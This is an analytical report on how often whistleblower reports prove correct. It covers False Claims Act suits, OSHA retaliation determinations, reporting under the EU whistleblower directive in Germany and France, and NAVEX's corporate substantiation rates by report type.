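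Supporters can also argue that a lower success rate may be worth accepting. Suppose insiders file 600 suits, of which 200 are right, and data miners file another 600, of which 60 are right. The success rate falls from 33% to 22%, but the government learns of 60 more frauds. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much it costs to investigate and answer the other 540 suits from data miners. TAF Coalition stresses the benefits, citing estimates that billions of dollars of fraud go undiscovered each year.

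In April 2026 the Justice Department launched an initiative called FOCUS, which welcomes data miners but gives priority to those whose methods can find fraud that would otherwise go undetected. They can meet the department's fraud lawyers to explain why their signals reliably indicate fraud.

If the growth in filings had brought weaker suits, recoveries per suit might have fallen. The table below is a rough test of this, based on the department's figures. It divides the money recovered from qui tam suits in each five-year period by the number of suits filed in the previous five years, to allow for the delay between filing and recovery.

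| Suits filed in fiscal years | Number filed | Recoveries in the next five years | Recovery per suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | 1,806 | $8.4 billion | $4.7 million |
| 2006–2010 | 2,138 | $16.2 billion | $7.6 million |
| 2011–2015 | 3,401 | $12.4 billion | $3.6 million |
| 2016–2020 | 3,362 | $14.2 billion | $4.2 million |

Recoveries per suit fell by about half when filings jumped after 2010, which gives the critics some support. But recoveries per suit had risen by more than half in the previous period, when filings also grew. The last figure drops to $3.7 million without the Janssen judgment, and none of the figures is adjusted for inflation. The fall could mean that more suits were false, that relators were reporting smaller frauds, or that there were fewer giant settlements. It is also too early to apply this test to the surge in data mining, since most of those suits date from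 fiscal 2024 or later.

### What a settlement without admission proves

The department's announcement for fiscal 2025 says that, except where indicated, the government's claims in the cases it describes are only allegations and nobody has determined liability. Independence Blue Cross paid its $22.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. The consulting company Accenture also admitted no wrongdoing when it agreed in September 2026 to pay $25 million over allegations that it had considered race and sex in hiring and promotion.

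A company may settle even if it expects to win. Suppose the government alleges a loss of $20 million, which the Act triples to $60 million. If the company's lawyers see a 20% chance of losing, the expected cost is $12 million before penalties. If a trial would add $8 million in legal fees, any settlement below $20 million saves the company money on average.

The two sides may also agree about the facts but disagree about the law. A company can accept that it had a particular hiring policy but deny that the policy made its claims for payment fraudulent. In that case the discloser described events accurately, but the settlement doesn't establish whether those events were wrongdoing.

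A settlement is still better evidence of wrongdoing than an untested complaint. The evidence is strongest when the government has investigated and intervened, and when the company pays far more than a trial would have cost. A small payment in a suit the government declined to join may mean only that the company wanted to avoid legal fees. Settlements of retaliation complaints are hard to interpret for the same reason.

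Some settlements come with further evidence of misconduct. In several cases from fiscal 2025, the department reduced what companies had to pay because they had cooperated. The cooperation it rewards includes self-reporting misconduct, sharing the results of internal investigations and removing the employees responsible. If a company has itself confirmed the misconduct, the lack of a formal admission matters much less.

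## How often are retaliation complaints upheld?

In fiscal 2023 OSHA made 3,649 determinations on retaliation complaints. Only 23 (0.6%) were merit findings, which are official findings that the employer retaliated, and 868 (24%) were settlements. Roughly one in four determinations was therefore favourable to the worker, nearly always through a settlement.

### What a worker has to show

OSHA looks for four things. The worker must have done something the law protects, such as reporting a hazard to a manager or a regulator. Somebody who influenced the employer's decision must have known or suspected that the worker had done it. The worker must have suffered an adverse action, meaning anything that could discourage a reasonable employee from reporting, such as dismissal or a threat to call the immigration authorities. Finally, the protected act must have helped cause the adverse action.

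Few employers put a retaliatory motive in writing, so investigators usually have to infer it. They look at how soon the punishment followed the report, whether managers showed hostility or kept changing their explanation, and how managers treated colleagues who broke the same rule but reported nothing. Investigators can also infer that the employer knew who made the report. For example, if someone complains about the only lathe in a plant with one lathe operator, the employer could easily guess who it was.

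Laws differ in what a worker must prove about the reason for her dismissal. Suppose a warehouse worker reports a blocked fire exit and her employer dismisses her a week later for repeated lateness. Under Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, she must show that she would have kept her job if she hadn't made the report, though the report need not be the only reason she lost it. Under six environmental laws, the report must have been a substantial or "motivating" factor, and the employer is not liable if it would more likely than not have dismissed her anyway. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and 15 other laws, the report need only have contributed to the decision in some way. The employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her regardless. So if the employer would probably have dismissed her for lateness anyway, but this is far from certain,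 she should lose under Section 11(c) but could win under Sarbanes-Oxley.

### From complaint to determination

OSHA's staff first check whether the complaint alleges all four elements, falls under a law that OSHA enforces, and was filed on time. The deadline is 30 days under Section 11(c) and 180 days under the law that protects truck drivers.

If the complaint passes, OSHA opens a case. *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, describes the usual steps. The employer submits its account, the worker can rebut it, and the investigator may interview witnesses and review documents. OSHA sometimes tries to mediate. If the case doesn't settle, the investigator writes up the evidence and decides whether it meets the reasonable-cause standard. Under Section 11(c), the Labor Department's lawyers then decide whether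 to sue. Under most of the other laws, OSHA issues a merit finding itself.

The counts for fiscal 2023 below come from OSHA. The percentages and six-year totals are calculated from its yearly tables.

| Outcome | All laws, fiscal 2023 | All laws, fiscal 2018–2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley only, fiscal 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit finding | 23 (0.6%) | 203 (1.1%) | 9 (1.1%) |
| Settlement | 868 (23.8%) | 4,570 (24.0%) | 156 (19.4%) |
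| Dismissal | 2,154 (59.0%) | 10,808 (56.9%) | 466 (58.0%) |
| Withdrawal | 562 (15.4%) | 3,097 (16.3%) | 83 (10.3%) |
| Move to federal court | 42 (1.2%) | 325 (1.7%) | 89 (11.1%) |
| Total | 3,649 | 19,003 | 803 |

Over the six years, 25.1% of determinations were merit findings or settlements. The settlement row combines OSHA's "settled" and "settled other" categories. According to Safety News Alert's *More companies in violation of whistleblower laws*, OSHA uses "settled other" for settlements that followed a referral to another authority.

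OSHA does not appear to have published outcomes for fiscal 2024 or 2025. In May 2026, its statistics page still showed fiscal 2023 as the latest year. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, OSHA reports completing 3,245 investigations in fiscal 2025 but doesn't say how they ended.

The merit rate fell by about two-thirds between fiscal 2016 and 2023. OSHA's *Whistleblower Docketed Cases Received* lists 63 merit findings among 3,402 determinations in 2016, or 1.9%. But the combined share of merit findings and settlements stayed between 24% and 27% in every year from 2016 to 2023, so workers' chance of a favourable outcome barely changed despite the fall in the merit rate.

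### Does an easier legal test help?

If the causation test mattered most, workers should do best under laws like Sarbanes-Oxley and worst under Section 11(c). Grouping OSHA's determinations for fiscal 2018 to 2023 by test gives a different order:

| What the report must have been | Laws | Merit findings | Merit findings and settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contributing factor (easiest to show) | Sarbanes-Oxley and 15 others | 87 of 5,757 (1.5%) | 20.0% |
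| A motivating factor | Six environmental laws | 11 of 278 (4.0%) | 25.2% |
| A "but-for" cause (hardest to show) | Section 11(c) and two rarely used laws | 105 of 12,968 (0.8%) | 27.4% |

Workers with the hardest test to meet had the largest share of favourable outcomes, but this doesn't mean that a hard test helps them. Under most of the other laws, the docket-and-dismiss rule for late and incomplete complaints adds weak cases to the count. Some of these laws also let workers take their cases to court, while no Section 11(c) cases left for court in these six years. The figure for environmental laws is based on only 11 merit findings, so it could easily be due to chance.

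### Why there are so few merit findings

Most complaints never become cases. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Improve Its Handling of Whistleblower Complaints During the Pandemic* (2020) covers the 4,101 complaints that OSHA received from February to May 2020. By the end of May, staff had closed 2,220 at screening, referred 568 to state agencies that run their own safety programmes, and docketed 1,133 as cases. The other 180 were still waiting. In fiscal 2025 OSHA received 14,125 complaints and docketed 3,352, or 24%.

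Screening therefore makes the merit rate look much lower if we count every complaint received. OSHA's outcome tables do not give total complaints for fiscal 2023, but 23 merit findings would be 0.16% of the 14,125 complaints received in 2025. Among docketed cases, screening should raise the merit rate, because it removes complaints that had no chance, so it can't explain why that rate is so low.

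Settlements are a better explanation. An employer facing strong evidence has good reason to settle before OSHA rules, and OSHA then makes no finding. In fiscal 2023 there were 38 settlements for every merit finding. If OSHA had instead upheld one in ten of the settled complaints, the merit rate would have been 3.0% rather than 0.6%. But some employers will have settled weak complaints to save money, as companies do in False Claims Act suits. OSHA planned to offer mediation in all eligible cases in fiscal 2026, which could lower the merit rate further even if it helps workers.

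Cases that move to court matter most under Sarbanes-Oxley, which lets a worker go to federal court if the Labor Department hasn't issued a final decision within 180 days. Over the six years, workers moved 89 Sarbanes-Oxley cases to court, almost ten times the number that OSHA upheld. Workers with strong evidence and a good lawyer may be the most likely to move their cases, and OSHA's tables don't show whether workers won in court.

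Even if we leave out settlements, withdrawals and cases that moved to court, OSHA still upheld only 1.8% of the complaints it decided over the six years, with 203 merit findings and 10,808 dismissals. The rate is this low even though OSHA needs less evidence than a judge would. Many workers probably couldn't prove their employer's motive. But OSHA also dismisses complaints because they were filed late or the worker stopped responding, so a dismissal doesn't always mean OSHA found that the employer did nothing wrong.

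### Did staff cuts lower the rate?

OSHA's budget document gives two figures for its whistleblower staff in fiscal 2025. The budget history lists 114 full-time equivalents, down from 145 in 2023, but another table gives the actual 2025 figure as 141, so much of the cut may have come later. Docketed complaints rose from 3,243 in 2023 to 3,352 in 2025. Fewer investigators per case could lead to less thorough investigations and fewer merit findings.

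Either way, the cut came too late to affect the published outcomes, which end in fiscal 2023. That year OSHA had its lowest merit rate since at least 2016, although it had more whistleblower staff than in 2019, 2020 or 2022. It also closed about 400 more cases than it opened. It made 744 more determinations than in 2022, and dismissals accounted for 510 of the increase. These totals could mean that OSHA was clearing weak cases from its backlog or that it was deciding cases too quickly.

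Later figures may be hard to compare with these. OSHA has proposed keeping only Section 11(c) cases, which make up about 70% of the complaints it receives, and moving the rest to a new Office of Civil Rights. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* lists Sarbanes-Oxley among the laws whose cases would move.

### Audits and appeals

Auditors have criticised OSHA's investigations for years. The Labor Department's inspector general titled a 2010 audit "Complainants Did Not Always Receive Appropriate Investigations". In 2015, auditors called on OSHA to keep strengthening the programme. *OIG Clears OSHA Office of Misconduct but Documents Major Problems* (Schweller, 2020) describes a third audit, which concluded that complaints in OSHA's Region IX "Were Not Complete or Timely". That region, based in San Francisco, also had the most new complaints per investigator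 in the pandemic audit, with 94 in four months compared with 53 nationally.

OSHA's investigations have also taken far longer than the 30, 60 or 90 days the law allows, depending on the statute. The average was 150 days in the 2010 audit, 238 in the 2015 audit and 279 in early 2020. Investigators told the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General that they could handle at most 20 open cases well, but some had 45. They were also postponing work on open cases to screen new complaints. The auditors warned that these delays could lead to lost evidence and witnesses, which probably hurts workers more than employers because the worker has to establish a violation. OSHA has since reduced the average age of its pending investigations, from 187 days in fiscal 2024 to 151 in 2025, but that figure isn't comparable with the average time taken to close a case.

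Slow and incomplete investigations are a reason to doubt some of OSHA's dismissals, but they don't show how many were wrong. Reversals on appeal would be better evidence. A worker whose Section 11(c) complaint is dismissed can ask OSHA's national whistleblower office for a review, and the office can uphold the dismissal, reopen the investigation or refer the case to the department's lawyers. OSHA cut the number of pending reviews by 61% in fiscal 2025, but its budget request doesn't report how many workers won.

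Under Sarbanes-Oxley and the other laws with administrative hearings, either side can object to OSHA's findings and ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. The judge applies the preponderance standard, so a worker who won at OSHA could lose at the hearing on much the same evidence. A hearing could also reverse a loss at OSHA, since witnesses face questioning that an investigator may not have been able to do. OSHA's outcome tables cover only its own determinations, so they don't show how often judges disagree with it.

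### Retaliation reports inside companies

Company investigators uphold retaliation claims much more often than OSHA does. In NAVEX's global benchmark report for 2026, the substantiation rate for retaliation reports was 16% in 2025. The closest OSHA figure, merit findings as a share of decided cases, was 1.1% in fiscal 2023.

Although a company that confirms retaliation is admitting to a legal problem, its investigators don't have to apply a statute or meet a filing deadline. They can also confirm a report about a spiteful supervisor and fix the problem before it becomes a legal dispute. Workers who go to OSHA may often be those whose employers have already rejected their complaints.

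Retaliation is still much harder to confirm than most things people report to their employers. NAVEX's *2026 Regional Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) gives a median substantiation rate for reports of all kinds of between 41% and 45% in each of its four regions in 2025. An investigator can check an expense claim against receipts, but seldom has a similar record of why a manager denied somebody a promotion.

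The rate also varies by region. NAVEX (2025) reported that Europe-based organisations upheld 32% of retaliation reports in 2024, compared with 28% for those based in Asia Pacific and 17% for those in North America. There are several possible explanations:

- **European law.** NAVEX presents the figures in the context of the EU whistleblower directive, which makes employers justify their treatment of a worker who has reported. This may encourage companies to take retaliation more seriously. But organisations based in Asia Pacific had almost as high a rate, so the directive is unlikely to be the whole explanation.
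- **Longer investigations.** The median case took 69 days to close in Europe and 19 in North America. If the extra time helped investigators to confirm more reports, however, we would expect Europe to have a higher rate for other kinds of report too. Overall rates in all regions were between 45% and 48%.
- **Fewer but stronger reports.** North American organisations received more than twice as many reports per employee as European ones, and a larger share of them concerned retaliation. If European workers report only when the evidence is strong, their reports will succeed more often.

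The last explanation seems the most plausible to me, and it means a higher rate need not reflect more retaliation. Multiplying each region's median volume of reports by the share about retaliation and the share upheld gives about 1.9 confirmed cases per 100,000 employees in Europe and 3.5 in North America. The calculation is rough because it mixes medians with overall percentages. The European rate also rests on fairly few reports. Judging by the shares NAVEX gives, organisations based in Europe received about 1,000 retaliation reports in 2025, compared with about 27,000 for those based in North America.

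### Why a retaliation ruling doesn't show who was right

Suppose Maria, a technician at a chemical plant, warns her manager that a pressure valve has corroded. Inspectors confirm it, and the plant replaces the valve. Two weeks later she loses her job along with the rest of the night shift. She files a retaliation complaint, but OSHA dismisses it because company records show that managers had approved the cuts a month before she spoke up.

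Her colleague Tom smells gas and calls the fire department, which finds no leak. His manager fires him by letter, giving the call as the reason. OSHA upholds his complaint because he reasonably believed there was a danger and his employer punished him for reporting it. Tom would count as a success in OSHA's statistics and Maria as a failure, even though only Maria was right about the danger.

Maria could also have lost for reasons unrelated to the valve's safety. If she had sent her warning anonymously, she might have been unable to show that her manager knew it was hers. If she had filed her complaint on the 31st day, she would probably have missed the deadline.

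OSHA requires a reasonable belief, so a merit finding is some evidence that the original report was not baseless. But when truck drivers refuse a trip because they say it would break a safety regulation, the law protects them only if the trip really would have broken it.

Some retaliation complaints don't involve an accusation. The same laws protect a worker who tells her manager she has hurt her back, even if she blames nobody. And OSHA hears only from workers who believe their employer punished them, so if the plant had replaced the valve and thanked Maria, her accurate warning would never have entered OSHA's figures.

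## What do the authorities set up under the EU whistleblower directive report?

Germany's federal reporting office received 1,802 reports in 2024 and sent 71 cases to prosecutors, but its annual report doesn't show how many of the reports were right. Nobody can calculate a substantiation rate for the European Union as a whole, because national authorities count different things and EU law requires statistics on outcomes only from countries that already hold them centrally.

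### Three ways to report

The directive protects disclosers who report internally to their employer, externally to a designated authority, or publicly, for example through a newspaper. Private organisations with 50 or more workers must run an internal channel. According to the EESC, the directive encourages people to try that channel first but lets them go straight to the authority.

Public disclosure has stricter conditions. French law, for example, protects people who go public if an earlier report got no proper response, if there is a serious and imminent danger to the public interest, if they risk retaliation, or if evidence might be concealed.

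The statistics from national authorities cover only external reports. Kölbel (2025) reviewed earlier research in *Die Institutionalisierung externen Whistleblowings in Deutschland durch die externe Meldestelle des Bundes* and concluded that only a single-digit or low double-digit percentage of insiders who know about wrongdoing report it outside their organisation. Most people who are willing to report start internally, and those who go outside tend to do so over matters they consider serious.

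External reports may therefore concern worse wrongdoing than reports to company hotlines, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. Some will come from people whose employer covered up a real breach, and others from people whose employer investigated properly and found nothing.

Whether disclosers are protected can also depend on which authority they report to. German whistleblower law protects an employee who reports to the federal office, but not one who takes the same facts to the police. Kölbel explains that older case law applies to the employee who goes to the police, and generally protects her only if she first tried and failed to resolve the problem internally. The Network of European Integrity and Whistleblowing Authorities, or NEIWA (2026), reports that disclosers in several other countries also lose protection if they go directly to the police or a prosecutor.

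### Who has to prove retaliation

The directive puts the burden of proof on the employer once a worker shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm. Suppose the hospital from the first section dismisses its clerk for poor work, and the evidence about her work is evenly balanced. A court that applied the directive properly would find for the clerk, because the hospital had not proved its case. The same evidence would not be enough for her to win a Section 11(c) case in an American court.

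This rule should raise the share of retaliation claims that succeed, but many countries apply it poorly. *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026) summarises research by the anti-corruption group Transparency International, which found that many national laws copy the directive's wording without ensuring that the burden of proof moves to the employer in practice.

NEIWA also says that the rule is applied unevenly and that indirect retaliation, such as passing someone over for opportunities, is especially hard to prove in some countries that treat retaliation as a crime. This is probably because criminal courts normally require the prosecution to prove guilt.

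The directive's statistics cover reports to authorities and the investigations that follow, not these disputes, so there is no European counterpart to OSHA's merit rate.

### What Article 27 asks for

Article 27 of the EU whistleblower directive requires member states to give the European Commission all relevant information about how the directive is working. It also asks for three sets of yearly statistics, all subject to conditions.

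| Statistic | When a country must send it |
|---|---|
| Reports received by the authorities | If available centrally |
| Investigations and proceedings that resulted, and their outcome | If available centrally |
| Estimated financial damage and amounts recovered | If available centrally and someone has established the amounts |

A country whose prosecutors, labour inspectors and tax offices each keep their own records may therefore have no outcomes to send. Article 27 doesn't require countries that do send outcomes, such as convictions, fines and closed files, to say how many reports were confirmed.

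NEIWA told the Commission in April 2026 that many countries send incomplete data, which often can't be compared. It blames the wording of Article 27, which doesn't clearly oblige every external channel to collect data in the same way. NEIWA's members include many of the authorities that run these channels, so they know the system firsthand.

### What the authorities publish

The table below gives figures for two German authorities and one French one. An empty cell means that the source gives no figure.

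| Authority and period | Reports received | Share in scope | Share known to have been investigated | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German federal office, second half of 2023 | 410 | | | |
| German federal office, 2024 | 1,802 | | 1.8–3.1% (calculated) | |
| German federal office, first half of 2025 | over 1,400 | | | |
| BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, per year | well over 1,000 | | | |
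| French Defender of Rights, 2024 | 519 | | | |
| French Defender of Rights, 2025 | more than 900 | | | |

The figures for the federal office come from *Jahresbericht 2024* (2025), the Externe Meldestelle des Bundes' annual report to the German parliament. Kölbel gives the approximate figure for BaFin and adds that the Federal Cartel Office received several hundred reports a year, while the channels at several other German authorities went practically unused. The French figures come from Modern Ghana's *Whistleblowing is on the rise in France*, a news report on the Defender's annual report.

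Reports rose quickly in both countries. The German office received more than three-quarters as many in the first half of 2025 as in the whole of 2024, and the French total grew by at least 73% in a year. Both authorities attribute the rise partly to greater public awareness. Denmark's National Whistleblower Scheme gives the same reason for a large rise in 2024, which came after it rebranded and described its remit more clearly.

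More reports therefore don't necessarily mean more wrongdoing. New disclosers may also be more or less accurate than earlier ones, and we can't tell which from the totals.

### Following Germany's reports through 2024

The German office first checks whether the discloser learned of the breach through work (the personal scope), then whether the law covers that type of breach (the material scope). The law covers all criminal offences, as well as breaches of certain EU rules and of rules that protect workers. The office rejects complaints about private matters, allegedly wrong court judgments, and facts that are already public.

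Next, the office decides whether the report contains enough to investigate. It can ask the employer, other people and other authorities for information, but it has few investigative powers of its own. If the report looks sound, the office can pass the case to a body that has those powers or contact the employer directly.

| Step in 2024 | Number | Share of the 1,802 reports (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
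| Cases sent to prosecutors | 71 | 3.9% |
| Of these, criminal investigations the office heard about | 33 | 1.8% |
| Cases sent to other authorities | 143 | 7.9% |
| Internal investigations begun at the employer | 23 | 1.3% |
| Court proceedings the office heard about | 0 | 0% |

The office sometimes sends one case to several bodies, so these groups may overlap. Depending on the overlap, between 143 and 237 cases went to a prosecutor, another authority or an internal investigation, equal to 8% to 13% of the reports received. These percentages are approximate because some cases from 2024 will have begun with reports from 2023, and the office will have dealt with some reports from late 2024 in 2025. This delay matters because reports rose sharply from September 2024.

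The range of 1.8% to 3.1% in the earlier table counts only the 33 criminal investigations and 23 internal ones. The low end assumes that all the internal investigations overlap with criminal ones, and the high end assumes that none do. The range probably greatly understates the share of reports that anyone investigated, because another 143 cases were sent to authorities such as labour inspectors, customs and tax offices, and the office does not say how many investigations they opened.

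Some of those authorities did confirm breaches. The Externe Meldestelle des Bundes reports that authorities responsible for workplace safety, the environment, fire protection and food hygiene visited sites after receiving its letters and stopped violations they found, but it doesn't say how often this happened. German law requires the office to publish the number of reports received, internal investigations begun, cases that led to criminal investigations or court proceedings, and cases passed to other authorities, but not the number of reports that proved correct.

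Confidentiality also keeps some reports from reaching an investigator. The office usually agrees with the discloser on what information it will pass on and to whom. If she leaves no means of contact or never checks the online system for messages, staff can't ask her which details might identify her, so they often can't forward the report, even if it is accurate.

The office is also small. Kölbel counted 11 full-time posts at the start of 2025, fewer than the government had planned. That is about one post for every 164 reports from 2024, and the office also received 814 requests for advice that year. Some of that advice may improve the reports, since staff can tell people in advance whether the law covers their case.

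### How France separates a whistleblower's status from the truth

France's figures are harder to interpret because the Defender of Rights has several jobs. The EESC says that the Defender directs whistleblowers to the right authority, certifies their status, and helps them if they face retaliation. The roughly 900 complaints in 2025 may therefore include requests for protection as well as reports of wrongdoing.

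One French case shows that a report and a request for protection can proceed separately. A public employee in Le Havre raised concerns about a conflict of interest in a contract to run a digital hub. The city had awarded the contract without competitive bidding to an organisation chaired by its deputy mayor. She filed a complaint in September 2023, and prosecutors opened an investigation. The city didn't renew her employment contract after 2023, and she alleged retaliation.

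In January 2025 the Defender recognised her as a whistleblower, which allowed her to challenge her treatment. The city is contesting that decision in court. French law requires a whistleblower to report in good faith and without direct payment, so recognition doesn't establish that the city broke any rules over the contract. Her allegation could still be true even if the court took away her status. If the Defender published the share of applicants it recognised, that figure would measure how many qualified for protection.

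French scope rules are also broader than Germany's. If a man personally sees a factory near his home dumping waste into a river, French law can protect him even though he doesn't work there. The German office would turn him away because he didn't learn about the dumping through work. The same report could therefore count as within scope in France but out of scope in Germany.

French law also covers threats to the public interest that break no law, and Danish law covers sexual harassment and severe conflicts between colleagues. Confirmed reports in these two countries can therefore concern matters that the EU directive doesn't require other countries to cover.

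### Authorities that receive reports but don't investigate them

NEIWA's *Results of the Working group on Whistleblower’s reports* (2025) describes a survey that 28 NEIWA members answered. Sixteen said they could receive and investigate reports, four could only receive them, and eight had other tasks, such as advising disclosers or forwarding reports. The table shows some of these differences.

| Authority | What it does with a report | Anonymous reports |
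|---|---|---|
| Italy's National Anticorruption Authority | Investigates | 41–60% |
| France's Defender of Rights | Investigates | 20% or less |
| Germany's federal office | Assesses it, then usually relies on other authorities | 61–80% |
| Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner | Mainly finds the right recipient and forwards it | 20% or less |
| Poland's Ombudsman | Makes a first check and forwards it | 20% or less |
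| Bulgaria's Commission for Personal Data Protection | Forwards it | Forbidden by law |

An authority whose job is to forward reports might never confirm any, even if it does that job perfectly. The bodies that receive the reports might confirm many of them, but may count them in general crime or inspection statistics that don't identify which cases came from whistleblowers.

Only nine authorities in the survey could say what share of their anonymous reports led to an investigation. Among those nine, the share was much higher where staff could write back to the sender, for example through a secure online mailbox. NEIWA says that when anonymous reports are not investigated, the lack of such a tool is usually the reason. This is plausible, but nine authorities are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in their powers or in the kinds of report they receive.

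Only nine of the 28 authorities knew how many investigations they had opened into anonymous reports. Few are likely to know how many anonymous reports were confirmed, which should be much harder to count because it requires waiting for the results of investigations.

### What the 2026 evaluations found

The EESC consulted 84 organisations for its 2026 evaluation, through a questionnaire and meetings in Denmark, France, Italy, Latvia and Romania. Forty completed the questionnaire, and 26 of those had worked on whistleblowing cases since their country adopted the new rules. Public authorities were the largest group of respondents, with 13 of the 40.

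These organisations can explain how well the system works for them and where it fails. But a questionnaire like this can't produce a substantiation rate, because it samples organisations and their views rather than whistleblowers' reports.

*How Effective Is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?* (Rebegea and Terracol, 2026), a Transparency International report, describes a lack of systematic data collection across the EU. The organisation's press release about its research, *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers*, argues that countries' failure to collect and publish data on cases and outcomes makes "meaningful oversight impossible".

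Nowers reports that the same research found authorities were processing few formally recognised whistleblowing reports. The suggested reasons were low awareness, narrow readings of the law and poor access to advice. The large German and French totals are compatible with this finding because they count reports received, many of which may never qualify for formal recognition. A low number of recognised reports is therefore weak evidence that disclosers are usually wrong.

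Two other studies from early 2026 contain percentages that readers could mistake for success rates. The Government Accountability Project and the Whistleblowing International Network scored the text of national laws against 20 standards, and the average was 71%. That score doesn't measure what happened to anyone's report.

The VoiceGuard project found that 80% of its respondents in Luxembourg felt their report had been handled professionally, while only 12.5% in the five other countries felt protected or well treated. But the project interviewed only 16 whistleblowers across all six countries, so the Luxembourg figure could represent four people out of five. Satisfaction also doesn't show whether a claim was substantiated, since a discloser can be satisfied with an investigation that finds nothing or unhappy with one that proves her right.

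The Commission had not published its evaluation by 30 April 2026, when Nowers wrote that it was due by the end of the year. The Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) also described it as under way that month. The Commission published an earlier report in July 2024, about seven months after the directive's deadline, but it dealt mainly with whether national laws met the directive's requirements. The new evaluation could include outcome data that countries have sent privately, but if NEIWA is right about the quality of those data, they won't support a reliable rate.

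### Why there is no EU-wide substantiation rate

An EU-wide rate would need a count of confirmed reports and a denominator that every country defined in the same way. Neither exists.

The denominator can change even within one country. The German office publishes all 1,802 reports it received in 2024, but the Commission asked it to pass on only those that met the directive's personal scope. If, hypothetically, half the reports had failed that test, the 33 known criminal investigations would equal 3.7% of the reports passed on, but 1.8% of those received. The German figures for the Commission must also combine the federal office's reports with those from BaFin and the Federal Cartel Office.

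The numerator is a bigger problem, because a referral or investigation shows only that staff thought a report deserved attention. In Germany, the 237 referrals and internal investigations suggest that at most about 13% of the reports received in 2024 could have been confirmed through those routes. The true figure could be far lower, and we would still know little about the other 87%.

NEIWA wants the EU to require external channels to collect and publish standardised data. These data would produce a substantiation rate only if the bodies that investigate also told the channels what they found. Germany's federal office already keeps a referred case open until the other authority has finished investigating, and then tells the discloser the result where secrecy laws allow. If it recorded those results in a consistent form, it could publish how many of each year's referred reports were confirmed.

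## How often are reports confirmed when most of them are investigated?

In NAVEX's data for 2025, investigators at the median organisation confirmed 44% of the reports on which they reached a finding. This is far higher than the SEC's award rate or OSHA's merit rate, partly because company investigators record whether the claim itself was right. Some public bodies that handle safety claims do the same, but their rates vary widely, and two rates for aviation safety are 8.5% and 89%.

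### How NAVEX arrives at 44%

NAVEX gathered 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. For each organisation, it calculated the share of decided allegations that proved wholly or partly correct, leaving out those with too little information. Its rate is the median of these shares, not a share of all 2.37 million reports.

The median gives a company with a dozen reports the same weight as one with 50,000. NAVEX excludes organisations that received fewer than ten reports in the year, but if an organisation's investigators decided only ten reports, one case changes its rate by ten percentage points.

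Rates varied widely around the 44% figure. The middle half of organisations had rates between 28% and 62%, while one in ten confirmed less than 8% of reports and another one in ten more than 83%. Much of the difference probably comes from what people report, which reports the company records, and how much evidence its investigators demand, since even better-informed employees are unlikely to be right ten times as often as those at other companies.

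These companies are also investigating themselves. Confirming that a senior executive paid bribes may expose the company to prosecution, which gives the investigator a reason to find the evidence insufficient. Confirming that a supervisor shouted at someone is much less risky for the company. Self-investigation could therefore lower the confirmation rate most for the most serious accusations.

NAVEX has an interest in the result, since it sells the software and presents a high rate as a sign of well-informed employees and effective investigations. Its clients have paid for a reporting system, so they may take reports more seriously than other employers do. The median rate has been steady, at 41% in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 46% in 2024, so 44% is unlikely to be a chance result, but this doesn't show that the investigators were right.

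### Which subjects investigators confirm most often

The table gives NAVEX's rates for some of its 24 report types, and the share of each type sent anonymously.

| Subject | Confirmed, 2024 | Confirmed, 2025 | Anonymous, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 90% | 83% | 7% |
| Insider trading | 80% | 79% | 30% |
| Misuse of assets | 77% | 74% | 21% |
| Data privacy | 69% | 74% | 8% |
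| Product quality and safety | 59% | 69% | 18% |
| Environment | 73% | 67% | 26% |
| Health and safety | 70% | 64% | 30% |
| Accounting and auditing | 61% | 46% | 29% |
| Harassment | 45% | 45% | 41% |
| Bribery and corruption | 39% | 40% | 41% |
| Unfair competition | 36% | 33% | 52% |
| Discrimination | 33% | 32% | 40% |

Investigators confirmed about two-thirds of reports on product safety, the environment, and health and safety, compared with a third of reports on discrimination. The simplest explanation is that they can inspect and photograph a hazard such as a blocked fire exit or a chemical spill. Discrimination, like retaliation, usually depends on a manager's motive, which is harder to prove.

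Investigators can check records much as they can inspect a physical hazard, which probably explains the high rate for misuse of assets. Bribery is harder to confirm because, although a payment leaves a trace, the people involved try to disguise what it was for. An employer can easily check whether an employee broke its rules on when staff may trade, and many of the confirmed insider trading reports may concern such breaches. The offence itself is harder to confirm because it depends on what the trader knew.

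The rates probably also depend on who sends the reports. Only 7% of reports of imminent threats were anonymous, compared with 52% of those about unfair competition. Many reports of threats are probably routine incident records, such as a security guard logging a fight in a car park. Many privacy reports may come from employees admitting their own mistakes, such as emailing a file to the wrong person. Nobody is likely to dispute claims like these, so the 83% and 74% rates are weak evidence of how often a person is right when she warns of a danger that her managers deny.

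NAVEX's definition also makes it easier for hazard reports to count as substantiated. Suppose an engineer warns that a pressure vessel has cracked and will burst within a month. If investigators find the crack, they can count her report as partly correct, even if the vessel would have lasted another ten years. The rates for safety reports therefore show how often investigators found something wrong, but are weaker evidence of how often disclosers judged the size of the danger correctly.

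The rates by subject are less stable than the overall median. Because some subjects attract few reports, NAVEX calculates these rates by pooling the reports of all its clients, which gives large organisations more influence. The rate for accounting fell by 15 points in one year. NAVEX doesn't list accounting among the categories in which the median organisation's rate fell, so a few large clients may have caused most of the drop. The rate for global trade fell from 76% in 2022 to 22% in 2023, then rose to 60% in 2024.

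### Named, anonymous and in-person reports

The median organisation confirmed 50% of reports from people who gave their names and 34% of anonymous ones. One possible reason is that people who hide their identity are more willing to exaggerate or lie. But they are also harder for investigators to question, and they tend to report subjects that are hard to confirm even when the discloser is named, such as unfair competition and bribery.

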